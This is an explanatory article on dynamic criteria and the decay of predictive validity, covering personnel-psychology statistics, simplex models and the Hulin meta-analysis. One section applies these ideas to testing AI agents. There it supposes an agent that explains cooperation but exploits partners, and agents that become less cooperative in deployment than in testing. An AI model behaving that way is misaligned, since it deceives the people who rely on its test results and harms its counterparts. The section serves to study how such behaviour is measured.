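# Dynamic criteria and the decay of predictive validity over time

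## What predictive validity and dynamic criteria mean

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement taken now forecasts later behaviour or performance. For example, an employer might test every applicant once, before hiring, and have supervisors rate each new worker at the end of every year. The employer can then check whether the people with high test scores also got high ratings, and the answer may differ between the first year and the fifth. Psychologists use *dynamic criteria* for the possibility that the performance a test forecasts itself changes over time. Since the 1950s they have argued over how common such change is and how much it weakens the tests' predictions. Anyone who tests how an AI agent tends to behave, and then relies on the result for months, has much the same problem.

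### The basic terms

The employer's test is the *predictor*, the earlier measure whose scores serve as the forecast. The yearly rating is the *criterion*, the later performance that the employer wants to forecast. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), states that establishing a selection test's criterion-related validity requires showing that the predictor is related to the criterion.

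The usual measure of that relationship is the *validity coefficient*, the correlation between predictor scores and the criterion across the people tested. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) works through an invented example with 400 people.

| Job performance | Low test score | Middle test score | High test score |
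|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Above average | 11 | 24 | 30 |
| Adequate | 40 | 144 | 53 |
| Unacceptable | 47 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Scoring the test levels from 1 to 3 and the performance levels from 1 to 4 gives a correlation of .40, which the Council describes as fairly ordinary for a validity coefficient. Such a test is useful but still makes many mistakes. Nearly half of the low scorers perform unacceptably, compared with 2 percent of the high scorers, but 2 percent of the low scorers turn out to be superior performers.

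When the employer compares one year with another, either of two statistical complications can make validity appear to change even though the underlying relationship has not.

One is measurement error. Supervisors are inconsistent, and noise in their ratings pulls the correlation down. The *correction for attenuation* estimates what the correlation would be without that noise, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (a reliability of 1 means no measurement error):

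$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Correcting a validity of .40 for a test reliability of .90 alone raises it only to .42. Ratings are usually much noisier than tests, and correcting for a rating reliability of .65 alone raises .40 to about .50. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, explains that selection researchers commonly correct for error in the criterion but not in the predictor, because the employer wants to forecast true performance but has to choose people on the imperfect scores it holds. Comparisons over time can mislead when the reliability of the ratings changes. A constant underlying correlation of .50 will show up as .45 in a year when the ratings have a reliability of .80, and as .40 in a year when it drops to .65.

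The other complication is *range restriction*, reduced variation in scores, which usually lowers a correlation. Suppose that by the fifth year all 100 low scorers in the table have left. Among the 300 who remain, the correlation is .24, although nobody's performance has changed. An early manual, *Employment Psychology*, recommended validating tests on new hires partly because applicants vary more in ability than established employees do. For a US military project covering 23 jobs, the National Research Council reports a median correlation between the general enlistment test and hands-on job performance of .26 before correction for range restriction and .38 after.

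These corrections are estimates and can be wrong. The standard formula for range restriction assumes that performance rises by the same amount with each step in test score. In the table, it rises faster from low to middle than from middle to high, so applying the formula to the 300 survivors gives about .35 rather than the original .40. The Council advises researchers to report the corrected and uncorrected figures together.

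### Ghiselli's argument

For most of the twentieth century, researchers validated a test by measuring the criterion only once, usually early. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) reports that psychologists and their clients relied on training grades or supervisor ratings for convenience, and quotes one critic's complaint that researchers concentrated "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate." The armed services traditionally validated their aptitude tests against performance in training, which is reasonable if training performance and later job performance are nearly the same.

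Edwin Ghiselli, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued in 1956 that job performance is more complicated than a single score collected at a single time. *Three Sources of Criterion Variance* (Inn, Hulin and Tucker, 1972) describes the three kinds of complexity he distinguished. *Static dimensionality* means that performance has several parts at any one moment, so a worker may be fast but careless. *Individual dimensionality* means that people can be good at the same job in different ways. For example, one sales clerk brings in money through salesmanship, while another is so courteous that customers go on to buy elsewhere in the store. *Dynamic dimensionality*, which concerns prediction over time, means that performance in the first month and in the thirtieth may be partly separate things, so a worker's standing on one may be a poor guide to the other.

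A single overall rating can hide changes in how someone performs. In an example from Inn and colleagues, a new employee concentrates on quality and scores 5 for quality and 1 for quantity. Later the employee concentrates on quantity and scores 1 for quality and 5 for quantity. The total is 6 both times, so the employer's records show no change.

Inn and colleagues also looked for all three kinds of complexity in the records of 184 telephone reservations agents at an American airline, using eleven measures (revenue, calls answered, lateness and so on) over five consecutive months. They found more than one dimension for each kind, including time. This is decent evidence that the complexity can exist even when everyone does the same job and a computer counts most of the output, but weak evidence of how common it is. Inn and colleagues did not claim that their particular results would generalize.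 All eleven measures were of performance, so the study doesn't show how much predictive power a hiring test would have lost over the same months.

This threatened one-time validation because, if early and late performance are partly different things, a coefficient from the first year describes only the first year. An employer could be choosing quick starters and turning away people who would have been its best workers by year five, and its validation study would never reveal it. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, point out that estimates of a testing programme's financial value often take its validity in training or early employment and extend it over a career. If validity changes systematically with time, they argue, those estimates may be badly wrong, and employers may need either to retest people periodically or to claim less for their tests.

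In *Some Perspectives for Industrial Psychology* (1974), Ghiselli took this idea further and suggested that established findings about workers can stop being true, because jobs change and so do the people who take them. He asked his colleagues to admit only that this might be true of a few facts, which is a much weaker claim than that tests generally stop working.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

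Part of the difficulty in settling the matter was that "dynamic criteria" covered several different kinds of change. In 1985 Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander, in a paper that also disputed much of the published evidence, separated three of them:

- a change in the group's average performance
- a change in the validity coefficient
- a change in the rank order of the workers on the criterion

Researchers assess changes in rank order with *rank-order stability*, the correlation between the same performance measure taken at two times. *Validity decay* is the fall in the validity coefficient as the criterion is measured later.

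The example of five invented workers shows how much these can differ. Each worker took a test before being hired and got a rating out of ten in year 1. The last three columns of the table show three alternative versions of year 5.

| Worker | Test | Year 1 | Year 5: everyone improves | Year 5: ranks shift, validity falls | Year 5: ranks shift, validity holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
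| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Average rating | | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with test | | .80 | .80 | .10 | .80 |
| Correlation with year 1 | | | 1.00 | .40 | .30 |

When everyone improves by two points, the average rises but validity stays at .80, because a correlation depends only on where people stand relative to one another. This change is mostly harmless for an employer choosing among applicants, but an equation fitted to the year 1 data would now underpredict the actual ratings by two points on average.

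In the version where validity falls, the average stays at 3 while worker E, who had the best test score and the best first-year rating, drops to fourth place. An employer who tracked only the average would not notice this change.

In the last column, the ranks shift even more than in the previous one, with a rank-order stability of .30, yet the test predicts as well as it did in year 1. This is possible because the test never explained all of the differences between workers, and the part it left unexplained can change without affecting its validity. If validity is *v* in both years, the correlation between the two years' ratings can lie anywhere from 2*v*² − 1 to 1. For a validity of .80, the lower limit is .28. For a more typical .40, it is −.68, so the order of the workers could largely reverse while the validity coefficient stayed the same. Low rank-order stability is therefore poor evidence,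 taken alone, that a test has lost its validity. However, if validity changes for a fixed group of workers, their relative standing must have changed too, at least in the spacing between them.

Rising averages are easy to find. For the military project, the National Research Council reports the hands-on performance of 7,093 service members, grouped by aptitude score and time in service. In all four aptitude groups, members with more experience performed better, and the higher-aptitude groups performed better at every stage. The lowest group after more than three years of service was still slightly below the highest group in its first year. This pattern resembles the "everyone improves" column, but the comparison is between different people at different stages of service, so it cannot establish how any one person's rank changed.

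According to Sturman (2007), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Dynamic Performance Research*, half a century of research had established that job performance changes, but not what this implies or how far the trends can be predicted. Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta, in *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change*, think researchers should track how each worker's performance changes over time and ask why workers differ. They found systematic trends in the performance of individual insurance salespeople.

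### Disposition measures for AI agents

Most of the tests so far have measured ability. Gottfredson says that designing a criterion measure includes choosing between maximal performance, what a person "can do", and typical performance, what the person "does do". A *disposition measure* measures typical performance. For an AI agent, it tests how the agent tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. For example, an agent might correctly explain why cooperation is beneficial and still take advantage of its partners whenever it can.

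A repeated cooperation game is a simple example. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always gets a player more points in a single round, but over many rounds a pair that keeps cooperating does better than a pair that keeps defecting. The tester might have the agent play 100 rounds against a *counterpart agent* (any agent, human or AI, that the tested agent interacts with) that starts by cooperating and then copies the tested agent's previous move. The tested agent's test score is the share of rounds in which it cooperates, say 80 percent.

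That score is a predictor, and it needs a criterion. If the agent goes on to negotiate with suppliers for a company, a sensible criterion might be the share of agreements it keeps when breaking them would be profitable. Calculating a validity coefficient requires a number of agents, just as the employer needed a number of workers. A tester could score thirty agents on the game, record what each does in deployment, and correlate the two sets of numbers after one month and again after six. Validity might be poor from the beginning, because a game for points is very different from a supply contract. That would make it a bad test, but it wouldn't be validity decay, which occurs only when a test that once predicted well stops doing so.

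The employer's statistics carry over badly to AI agents in one respect. An employer picking the best applicants cares mainly about rank, but a company deciding whether to let an agent negotiate unsupervised is more likely to want a minimum level of cooperation, so a change in the average matters a great deal. If all thirty agents became 40 percentage points less cooperative in deployment, the validity coefficient would not change, but an agent that had seemed safe at 80 percent would cooperate only 40 percent of the time. How long a score from today's game forecasts an agent's behaviour in deployment therefore includes two questions, which are how long the more cooperative agents remain the more cooperative ones and how long an agent that scored 80 percent keeps cooperating at about that rate.

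## The simplex pattern and what it implies for prediction

When researchers measure the same people's performance several times, scores from neighbouring occasions usually correlate most strongly, with correlations shrinking as the interval grows. Psychometricians call a correlation matrix with this pattern a *simplex*. Louis Guttman introduced the idea in the 1950s, and Lloyd Humphreys discussed it in relation to task practice in 1960. Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, calls it a "fundamental and ubiquitous" finding in studies of practice.

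Hiring tests do not always lose validity in the same way. Even if a worker's first-year rating is a poor guide to the fifth-year rating, a test taken before the first year is not necessarily a worse one. A small model shows when it is and when it isn't.

### How a simplex arises

Suppose that a worker's performance each year is a fraction of last year's performance plus something new:

$$P(t) = a\,P(t-1) + u(t)$$

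Here *P*(*t*) is the worker's performance at wave *t*, relative to the group average, and *a* is the fraction that carries over from one wave to the next. The term *u*(*t*) is the new change, such as the effect of an illness or a newly learned technique, and is unrelated to the worker's earlier performance. Suppose also that the variance between workers stays at 1. The new changes must then have a variance of 1 − *a*² to replace the variance that does not carry over.

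The correlation between neighbouring waves is *a*. For waves two apart, substituting the equation into itself gives

$$P(t) = a^2 P(t-2) + a\,u(t-1) + u(t)$$

Neither of the new changes is related to *P*(*t* − 2), so the correlation is *a*². Each additional wave multiplies it by *a* again, and the correlation at lag *k* (between waves *k* apart) is *a*ᵏ. For *a* = .90, five waves look like this:

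| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Wave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Wave 2 | .90 | 1.00 | | | |
| Wave 3 | .81 | .90 | 1.00 | | |
| Wave 4 | .73 | .81 | .90 | 1.00 | |
| Wave 5 | .66 | .73 | .81 | .90 | 1.00 |

The correlation falls to .35 at lag 10 and .12 at lag 20, and continues to fall towards zero. This decline doesn't require any change in the process. In this model, the same rule applies at every wave, and the order of the workers still shifts because each wave adds new changes. Ackerman, by contrast, takes the simplex as a sign that the underlying determinants of performance change during practice.

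The model assumes constant variance for convenience. In 24 short practice experiments that Ackerman reviewed, the spread between people's response times shrank by 34 percent on average. If the analyst rescales the scores to a variance of 1 at each wave, the model still works, except that *a* may differ from wave to wave. The correlation between two distant waves is then the product of the correlations between each pair of adjacent waves from one to the other.

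In other simplexes, old changes never fade. Joreskog (1970), in *Estimation and Testing of Simplex Models ANCOVA*, formulated some of his models as a Wiener process, which amounts to setting *a* to 1 and letting the spread of scores grow. If everyone starts at the same level and the changes are equally large at each step, the correlation between waves 1 and 5 is .45, while correlations between neighbouring waves rise from .71 to .89. People's relative standing gradually settles because each new change is small compared with the differences already accumulated.

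### What measurement error adds

Real performance scores contain measurement error, and a simplex with error added is a *quasi-simplex*. Boomsma and Molenaar describe it as an underlying series in which each value depends on the previous one and is measured with error at every wave. The error and the new change *u* both look like random noise at any one wave, but *u* carries forward. For example, a worker who masters a new technique this year will probably still benefit next year, whereas a supervisor's bad mood on the day of the rating has no effect on the next rating. *Measurement Error and Person Specific Reliability in Multilevel Autoregressive Modeling* warns that psychologists' usual time-series models include the carried-forward changes but leave out measurement error.

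If the reliability of the ratings is .80 at every wave, measurement error multiplies every correlation between different waves by .80. With *a* = .90, the observed correlations at lags 1 to 4 are .72, .65, .58 and .52. An analyst with only two waves might take .72 as the yearly stability of performance and compound it, predicting a correlation of .27 at lag 4. The actual correlation is nearly twice as high because most of the initial drop came from measurement error, which reduces the correlation by the same factor at every lag.

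A third wave makes it possible to separate the two. The sociologist David Heise's method estimates reliability by multiplying the two neighbouring correlations and dividing by the correlation between the first and third waves:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}} = \frac{.72 \times .72}{.648} = .80$$

Dividing the observed correlation between the first and third waves by this reliability gives .81, which is the correct value for true performance. The correction can be large. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) reports observed 20-year retest correlations for personality of between .72 and .85, which the correction raises to at least .83, implying an annual stability above .99. According to the same article, three waves are too few to test the method's assumptions. If reliability rose over the period, for instance, the correction would be wrong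 and the analyst could not tell.

A quasi-simplex model can fit data well even if performance doesn't change randomly. Suppose each worker improves at a steady rate, but some improve faster than others. Fast improvers overtake slow ones, so correlations can still shrink as the interval between measurements grows. Rogosa and Willett found that the quasi-simplex model fitted data built from straight-line growth of this kind. However, Mandys, Dolan and Molenaar (1994), in *Two Aspects of the Simplex Model*, found that such data do lead to rejection of the model under various circumstances. The distinction matters for prediction because a test might be able to forecast a worker's steady rate of improvement, but not random changes.

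### The validity recursion

Now add a test that each worker takes once, before wave 1, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. Let *v*(*t*) be its validity at wave *t*. Taking the covariance of the test with both sides of the performance equation gives

$$v(t) = a\,v(t-1) + g$$

where *g* is the covariance between the test score and the new change *u*(*t*). At each wave the old validity shrinks by the factor *a*, and *g* adds something back. If high scorers tend to gain ground on their colleagues as time passes, *g* is positive. The table shows three cases for *a* = .90.

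| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Wave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0, validity starts at .50 | .50 | .45 | .41 | .36 | .33 |
| *g* = .05, validity starts at .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| *g* = .05, validity starts at .18 | .18 | .21 | .24 | .27 | .29 |

All three cases have the same correlations among performances, those shown in the five-wave matrix above. A simplex among performances therefore does not by itself imply that validity decays.

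Even a fairly small *g* affects validity. With *a* = .90, a *g* of .05 holds validity at .50, although it is equivalent to a correlation of only .11 between the test and each year's new change. In general, validity moves towards *g*/(1 − *a*), which is .50 here, falling if it starts above that level and rising if it starts below.

*g* should be zero when the predictor is itself an earlier performance, such as a trial week on the job. Such a predictor belongs to the same series as the later performances, and the new changes are by definition unrelated to it, so its validity falls exactly as the simplex does. Ackerman's main objection to Henry and Hulin, who had concluded in 1987 that predictive validity declines universally, was similar. He argued that they had made an untenable assumption in equating ability with job-sample measures. An ability test may partly measure how quickly someone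 learns, which affects later changes in performance. The case for universal decline therefore assumes that *g* is zero, but whether it is zero is an empirical question about each test.

Ackerman also found validities moving in opposite directions when he reanalysed experiments by Edwin Fleishman and colleagues. People in these experiments practised three simple tasks, including a reaction-time task and one that involved tracking a rotating target. With practice, performance on all three correlated less with perceptual speed (how fast a person completes easy tests such as finding a given letter in random text) and more with how fast the person could move an arm. Ackerman argues that people must first work out what to do in a new task, and that physical speed becomes the main limit once they have. For moderately complex tasks, he predicts that the correlation with perceptual speed first rises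 and then falls. The recursion can reproduce this if *g* changes from wave to wave.

These laboratory tasks are good evidence that the same performances can become harder to predict from one test and easier to predict from another, but they don't show how often this happens at work. In real jobs, a later study of sewing-machine operators found a similar mixture, Hulin and colleagues' meta-analysis found mostly declines, and the validity of some personality measures has risen.

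Under a pure simplex, a test can keep its validity constant for only a limited time. The new changes in performance are unrelated to one another, so a test taken once must share a separate part of its variance with each of them. In the constant-validity case, the test shares 25 percent of its variance with performance at wave 1 and about 1.3 percent with each later change, so all of its variance would be used up after 57 changes. With yearly ratings, that is longer than a career, so the limit hardly matters. More generally, a test can keep a validity of *v* indefinitely only if something in performance is permanent too, so that the average correlation among the performances stays at or above *v*² in the long run, which is .25 for a validity of .50.

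### Models with a floor

Many researchers think something is. In a trait-state model, a person's score is the sum of a permanent part and a part that changes. David Kenny and Alex Zautra's version, known as STARTS, has three components, which *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research* sets out as a stable trait, a temporary deviation that partly carries over to the next occasion, and measurement error. If the permanent part makes up a share *s* of the true variance and the deviations carry over at the rate *b*, the correlation between true scores at lag *k* is

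$$r(k) = s + (1-s)\,b^k$$

As the interval grows, the second term approaches zero and the correlation levels off at *s*. The next table compares the pure simplex with a model in which half the variance is permanent and *b* is .80, so that both have a correlation of .90 at lag 1.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 4 | Lag 10 | Lag 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simplex | .90 | .81 | .66 | .35 | .12 |
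| Half the variance permanent | .90 | .82 | .70 | .55 | .51 |

A study lasting two or three years could hardly distinguish a correlation that decays to zero from one that levels off above it, yet the two patterns have very different implications for the twentieth year. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, make the same point about retest correlations for adult personality traits, which average about .65. They fit two curves to the same data, one falling to zero and the other levelling off at around .55. They conclude that researchers can learn little about how enduring a trait is from any single retest correlation, and that they need at least three waves, preferably many more, to estimate where the curve is heading.

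The permanent part could be genetic or a stable feature of someone's surroundings. In Fraley and Roberts's model, it gives each person a level around which he or she fluctuates. Random events push the person away from that level, but their effects fade. In a pure simplex, the influence of the person's starting position slowly fades too.

Validity can have a floor as well. Suppose a test has a validity of .50 at wave 1, of which .35 comes from its relationship with the permanent part of performance and .15 from its relationship with the changing part. If *b* = .80 and the test is unrelated to later deviations, validity falls to .41 by wave 5 and eventually levels off at .35. If the test measured only the changing part, validity would fall to zero. A high floor for the correlations among performances therefore doesn't guarantee a high floor for the test's validity, because the test might mainly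 measure the changing part.

There is reasonably good evidence that retest correlations for personality level off above zero, though it is thinner than the size of the datasets suggests. Fraley and Roberts assembled 3,218 retest correlations from 124 samples with 50,207 participants. For Neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, scores at age 1 correlate .30, .22 and .22 with scores at ages 2, 3 and 4, and .13, .14, .12 and .18 with scores at ages 5, 6, 15 and 20. In a pure simplex, correlations that fell so quickly in early childhood should have been very near zero by age 20. But only two of these correlations extend past age 6, and they come from different studies.

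Across the whole Neuroticism matrix, Fraley and Roberts's full model had a root mean square error of .186, compared with .250 for a version without a permanent part. The full model had more freedom to fit the data, so some improvement was expected. Even so, it's hard to see how a model whose predictions must approach zero could produce the flat stretch.

It is less clear how soon correlations reach their floor. A meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack, discussed in Replication Index, suggested that for the oldest age group, 80 percent of the variance is stable and the correlations reach their floor very quickly. If so, people's scores should correlate as highly over twenty years as over ten, but Replication Index doubts this. A slow decline over decades would look much like a floor in most studies.

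Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, fitted a model of this type to measures of people's willingness to take risks, drawing on a database of 74,264 retest correlations. Their formula multiplies the floor equation by the reliability of the measure. They estimated an average reliability of .61 for questions about attitudes to risk and only .25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. After accounting for reliability, the patterns of change looked broadly comparable. So when people rank very differently on a lottery task a year later, the most likely explanation is that the task was noisy both times, rather than that their attitudes changed greatly.

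### How stable is job performance?

Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen (2005), in *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency*, applied this kind of reasoning to job performance in a meta-analysis. They distinguished three quantities. *Temporal consistency* is their term for rank-order stability as observed. *Test-retest reliability* is what the observed correlation would be if nobody's true performance had changed, and *stability* is the correlation between true performances, with the unreliability removed. The observed correlation is roughly the product of the other two:

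$$r_{\text{observed}} = \text{reliability} \times \text{stability}$$

Distinguishing low reliability from change in true performance requires correlations at more than one interval. For example, sales figures and typing scores could both have a one-year correlation of .60. Suppose the sales figures have a reliability of .60, but the salespeople's true performance never changes. The typing scores are perfectly reliable, but true typing performance has a yearly stability of .60 and follows a pure simplex. After one week, the correlation is still .60 for sales but .99 for typing. After five years, it is .60 for sales and .08 for typing. Reliability determines the correlation at intervals too short for true performance to change, and stability determines how the correlation falls as the interval grows.

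This is safer than treating a single retest correlation as a reliability. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* points out that the two are equal only under assumptions that researchers can rarely satisfy.

Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen's highest estimate of test-retest reliability was .83, for subjective ratings of people in simple jobs, and their lowest was .50, for objective measures of performance in complex ones. Their estimates of stability over one year ranged from .85 to .67. Correlations fell as the interval grew but leveled off above zero, as they would if part of performance were permanent.

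Objective measures were less reliable than supervisors' opinions, plausibly because output counts pick up luck and market conditions, while a supervisor who likes a worker tends to go on liking that worker. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found a reliability of only .52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's overall performance, and agreement between raters was always lower than a single rater's consistency. A supervisor's lasting bias counts as error in a comparison between supervisors, but as reliable variance in a comparison of the same supervisor's ratings over time. That bias could produce some of the apparent floor in the correlations. With an objective measure, a good sales territory that someone keeps for ten years could have the same effect. The finding that correlations level off above zero is therefore stronger evidence of stability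 in performance scores than of anything permanent in the workers.

These estimates also indicate how strongly a hiring test would have to correlate with later changes in performance to keep its validity. Unreliable ratings don't cause decay if their reliability stays constant, but changes in true performance can. If a test correlates .50 with true performance in the first year and is unrelated to all later changes, then under a pure simplex its validity would fall to .26 by the fifth year with a yearly stability of .85, and to .10 with a stability of .67. To stay at .50, the test would have to correlate .14 with each year's new changes if stability is .85, and .22 if it is .67. The declines would be smaller if performance has a permanent part and the test is related to it.

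## The dispute over whether ability tests lose validity with time

Between 1985 and 1990, personnel psychologists argued in print about whether ability tests predict later performance as well as they predict early performance. One side held that validity is broadly constant and that most reported declines were statistical artifacts. The other held that decline is close to universal and large enough to cast doubt on the benefits of hiring tests. The two sides drew on some of the same studies, so much of the argument was about which studies to count as evidence and how to analyse them.

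### The case for stability

In 1985 Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander ran significance tests on the changes reported in studies that other psychologists had cited as examples of dynamic criteria. Few of the changes in validity were larger than chance could explain. The researchers attributed much of the remaining change to range restriction and unreliable measures of performance.

Either artifact can produce a trend only if it changes over time. Hulin and colleagues describe how a ceiling could gradually reduce the variation in performance scores. As workers become skilled, more of them reach the highest possible score, and the measure no longer separates the best from the good. If most beginners score near zero, this floor will make validity look low at first and then seem to rise.

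Schmidt, Hunter, Outerbridge and Goff (1988), in *Joint Relation of Experience and Ability With Job Performance*, used data from 1,474 soldiers in four army jobs to test whether the performance gap between high-ability and low-ability soldiers changes with experience. On work samples, job knowledge tests and supervisors' ratings, the gap stayed about the same for roughly the first five years, as soldiers at all ability levels improved at similar rates.

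The gap between high and low scorers can stay the same while the correlation falls, so parallel curves do not quite establish constant validity. Suppose that performance rises by .40 for each standard deviation of test score, and that all other differences between workers have a variance of .84. The total variance is then 1, and validity is .40. If the standard deviation of those other differences is one and a half times as large by year five, validity drops to .28. High scorers would still outperform low scorers by as much as before, so hiring them would be worth just as much to an employer.

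The soldiers at different stages of experience were also different people. If the low scorers who performed badly had left the army early, the experienced low scorers would be unusually good, and the gap between high and low scorers would look narrower than it was. That bias would make parallel curves less likely to appear, but other biases, such as the promotion of the most able soldiers out of the four jobs, could make them more likely.

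### The case for decline

Henry and Hulin argued in 1987 that ability tests do lose validity with time. They reviewed earlier research and analyzed the records of professional baseball players, whose performance in one season predicted later seasons less well as the interval grew. According to Hulin and colleagues, the review found that validity fell in most areas of skilled performance. The evidence included coordination tasks lasting an hour or two, 15 weeks of flight training, and the careers of engineers over 20 years and of scientists over five decades.

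The two career studies are less relevant than they look because neither studied an ability test. One used engineers' salaries to predict their later salaries, and the other used scientists' output in earlier decades to predict their output in later decades. The baseball records have the same limitation, which was Ackerman's main objection to Henry and Hulin's conclusion.

In 1989 Austin, Humphreys and Hulin criticized the 1985 reanalysis. Barrett and Alexander defended their conclusion in a rejoinder the same year.

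The significance tests were weak evidence for stability because they can easily miss a real decline. Suppose that validity truly falls from .40 to .25 in a sample of 100 workers whose performance on the two occasions correlates .50. A standard test at the 5 percent level would detect this fall only about 37 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take around 300 workers, and many validation samples were much smaller.

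Comparing neighbouring periods makes the decline even harder to detect. If the same fall happens in four equal steps, the chance of detecting the first step is only about 11 percent, even though the comparison is more precise because neighbouring performances correlate more highly. An analyst could test every step, find nothing significant and conclude that validity was stable when it had dropped by more than a third. Analysts need a test for a consistent trend across the whole series, and preferably across many studies.

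### The 1990 meta-analysis

In 1990, Hulin and colleagues collected 41 articles containing 77 validity sequences, each with at least three correlations between one predictor and the same people's performance at different times. In 54 sequences, the predictor was a separate measure, usually an ability test, taken before the performance. In the other 23, it was the first measurement of the performance or ability itself.

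For each sequence, they plotted the coefficients in time order, fitted a straight line and took the difference between the line's two ends as the change in validity. This is less sensitive to sampling error than subtracting the last coefficient from the first. Where the articles gave enough information, they corrected the coefficients for changes in range and reliability and refitted the line.

Validity fell in 44 of the 54 predictive sequences and in all 23 of the others. If validity were equally likely to rise or fall, about 27 of the 54 would have fallen. The average size of the fall depends heavily on the corrections:

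| Analysis of the predictive sequences | Change in validity, first to last |
|---|---|
| Mean, no corrections | −.15 |
| Mean, corrected for both artifacts | −.60 |
| Median, corrected for both artifacts | −.29 |
| Mean, corrected for both artifacts, without the two most extreme values | −.45 |

The average correlation between validity and time was −.80 in the predictive sequences and −.94 in the other sequences. Hulin and colleagues concluded that validity declined enough over time "to raise serious questions about the benefits of using selection tests."

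One exception that bears directly on the artifact explanation comes from studies at more than 20 law schools. They tracked how well the law school admission test (LSAT) and undergraduate grades predicted students' grades in each of the three years. The validity of the LSAT fell steadily, while that of undergraduate grades held steady or rose slightly.

Both predictors were used to forecast the same grades for the same students, so if third-year grades had simply been noisier than first-year grades, or closer together, both validities should have fallen. Hulin and colleagues use this contrast to argue that problems with the criterion cannot explain why the validity of undergraduate grades held up. It also suggests that such problems cannot fully explain why the LSAT's validity declined. They saw no obvious explanation for the difference and suggested that law schools might be an unusual setting.

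Hulin and colleagues gave less weight to the remaining exceptions. In 1963, Fleishman and Rich found, as they had expected, that sensitivity to the position and movement of one's own body became a better predictor of performance on a coordination task with practice. An experiment by Hinrichs also produced mostly rising validities, but its sample was very small and the coefficients varied widely from trial to trial. Kaufman's 1972 study of engineers produced three more rising sequences, but Hulin and colleagues suspected flaws in its performance measures, which included papers written and patent disclosures. Still, Kaufman studied people at work over several years, which is closer to an employer's problem than most of the laboratory experiments were.

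### How well the numbers hold up

The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The average of −.60 comes from only 14 sequences, because most articles did not report the data needed for both corrections. None of the sequences in which validity rose could be corrected for either artifact, so the corrected average leaves them out, while the uncorrected average of −.15 includes them. The two averages differ partly because their samples differ, so the gap does not show that artifacts had hidden three-quarters of the decline. Every sequence with both corrections showed a fall, but this means little because the rising sequences were left out.

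The most extreme corrected value was −1.21. A fall that large would take a test's validity from, for example, .80 to −.41, so that people with higher scores would tend to perform worse. The value is much more likely to result from the corrections and the fitted line than to describe any real test.

The summary figures are also hard to reconcile. If 14 values average −.60, removing −1.21 and −.10 should leave an average of −.59, not −.45. An average of −.45 after removing them would imply a full average of −.48. With a median of −.29, an average of −.60 would also require the seven largest falls to average at least .91, yet Hulin and colleagues describe −1.21 as a single extreme value. They may have weighted the values without saying so. The median is the safest of the three figures, though it is still based on only 14 sequences.

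The correction for unreliability enlarges almost any decline in validity. If validity falls from .40 to .20 and the performance measure has a constant reliability of .64, the corrected values are .50 and .25, so the fall grows from .20 to .25. It is therefore unsurprising that the correction steepened the decline in 25 of 31 sequences. However, the correction should have removed the declines if worsening reliability had caused them, and its failure to do so counts against Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander.

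The other problem is the estimate of reliability. The articles gave no reliabilities about 90 percent of the time, so Hulin and colleagues used the correlation between neighbouring trials instead. That correlation reflects real change in performance as well as noise. As people settle into a task, neighbouring trials tend to correlate more highly, and the method treats this as an improvement in reliability. Suppose performance is measured perfectly and the correlation between neighbouring trials rises from .71 to .89, as in the Wiener process described earlier. A test with a constant validity of .40 would then have a "corrected" validity that falls from .47 to .42.

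The range correction can also make a constant validity appear to change. Hulin and colleagues adjusted each coefficient to the average spread of performance across the trials in its study. This makes sense if a ceiling has compressed the later scores, or if the weaker performers have left. But sometimes practice increases all the differences between people in proportion, which has no effect on a correlation. If the spread doubled this way, the standard formula would turn a constant validity of .40 into a fall from .55 to .31. If the spread halved, the formula would produce an equally large rise.

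The range correction steepened the decline in 7 of 15 sequences, about as many as expected by chance. This is also a problem for the artifact explanation, because if shrinking variation had produced most of the declines, correcting for it should have made nearly all of them smaller.

The correlation of −.80 between validity and time measures how consistent the declines were, not how large. Validities of .41, .40 and .39 would give a perfect −1.00. Many sequences were short, and three equally spaced values always produce a correlation of at least .50 in one direction or the other, whatever their order. Hulin and colleagues also averaged the correlations after a transformation that stretches values near 1 and −1, which gives strong correlations more weight. The average of −.99 and −.20, for example, becomes −.89 rather than −.60.

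The sequences were also not all independent. When an article reported several tests, each test contributed its own sequence, even though all of them predicted the same performances by the same people. An unusual change in performance in that study could therefore make several sequences decline together. The 44 declines amount to fewer than 44 independent findings, though they would have to overlap a great deal for chance to plausibly explain the imbalance.

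### Do the results apply to jobs?

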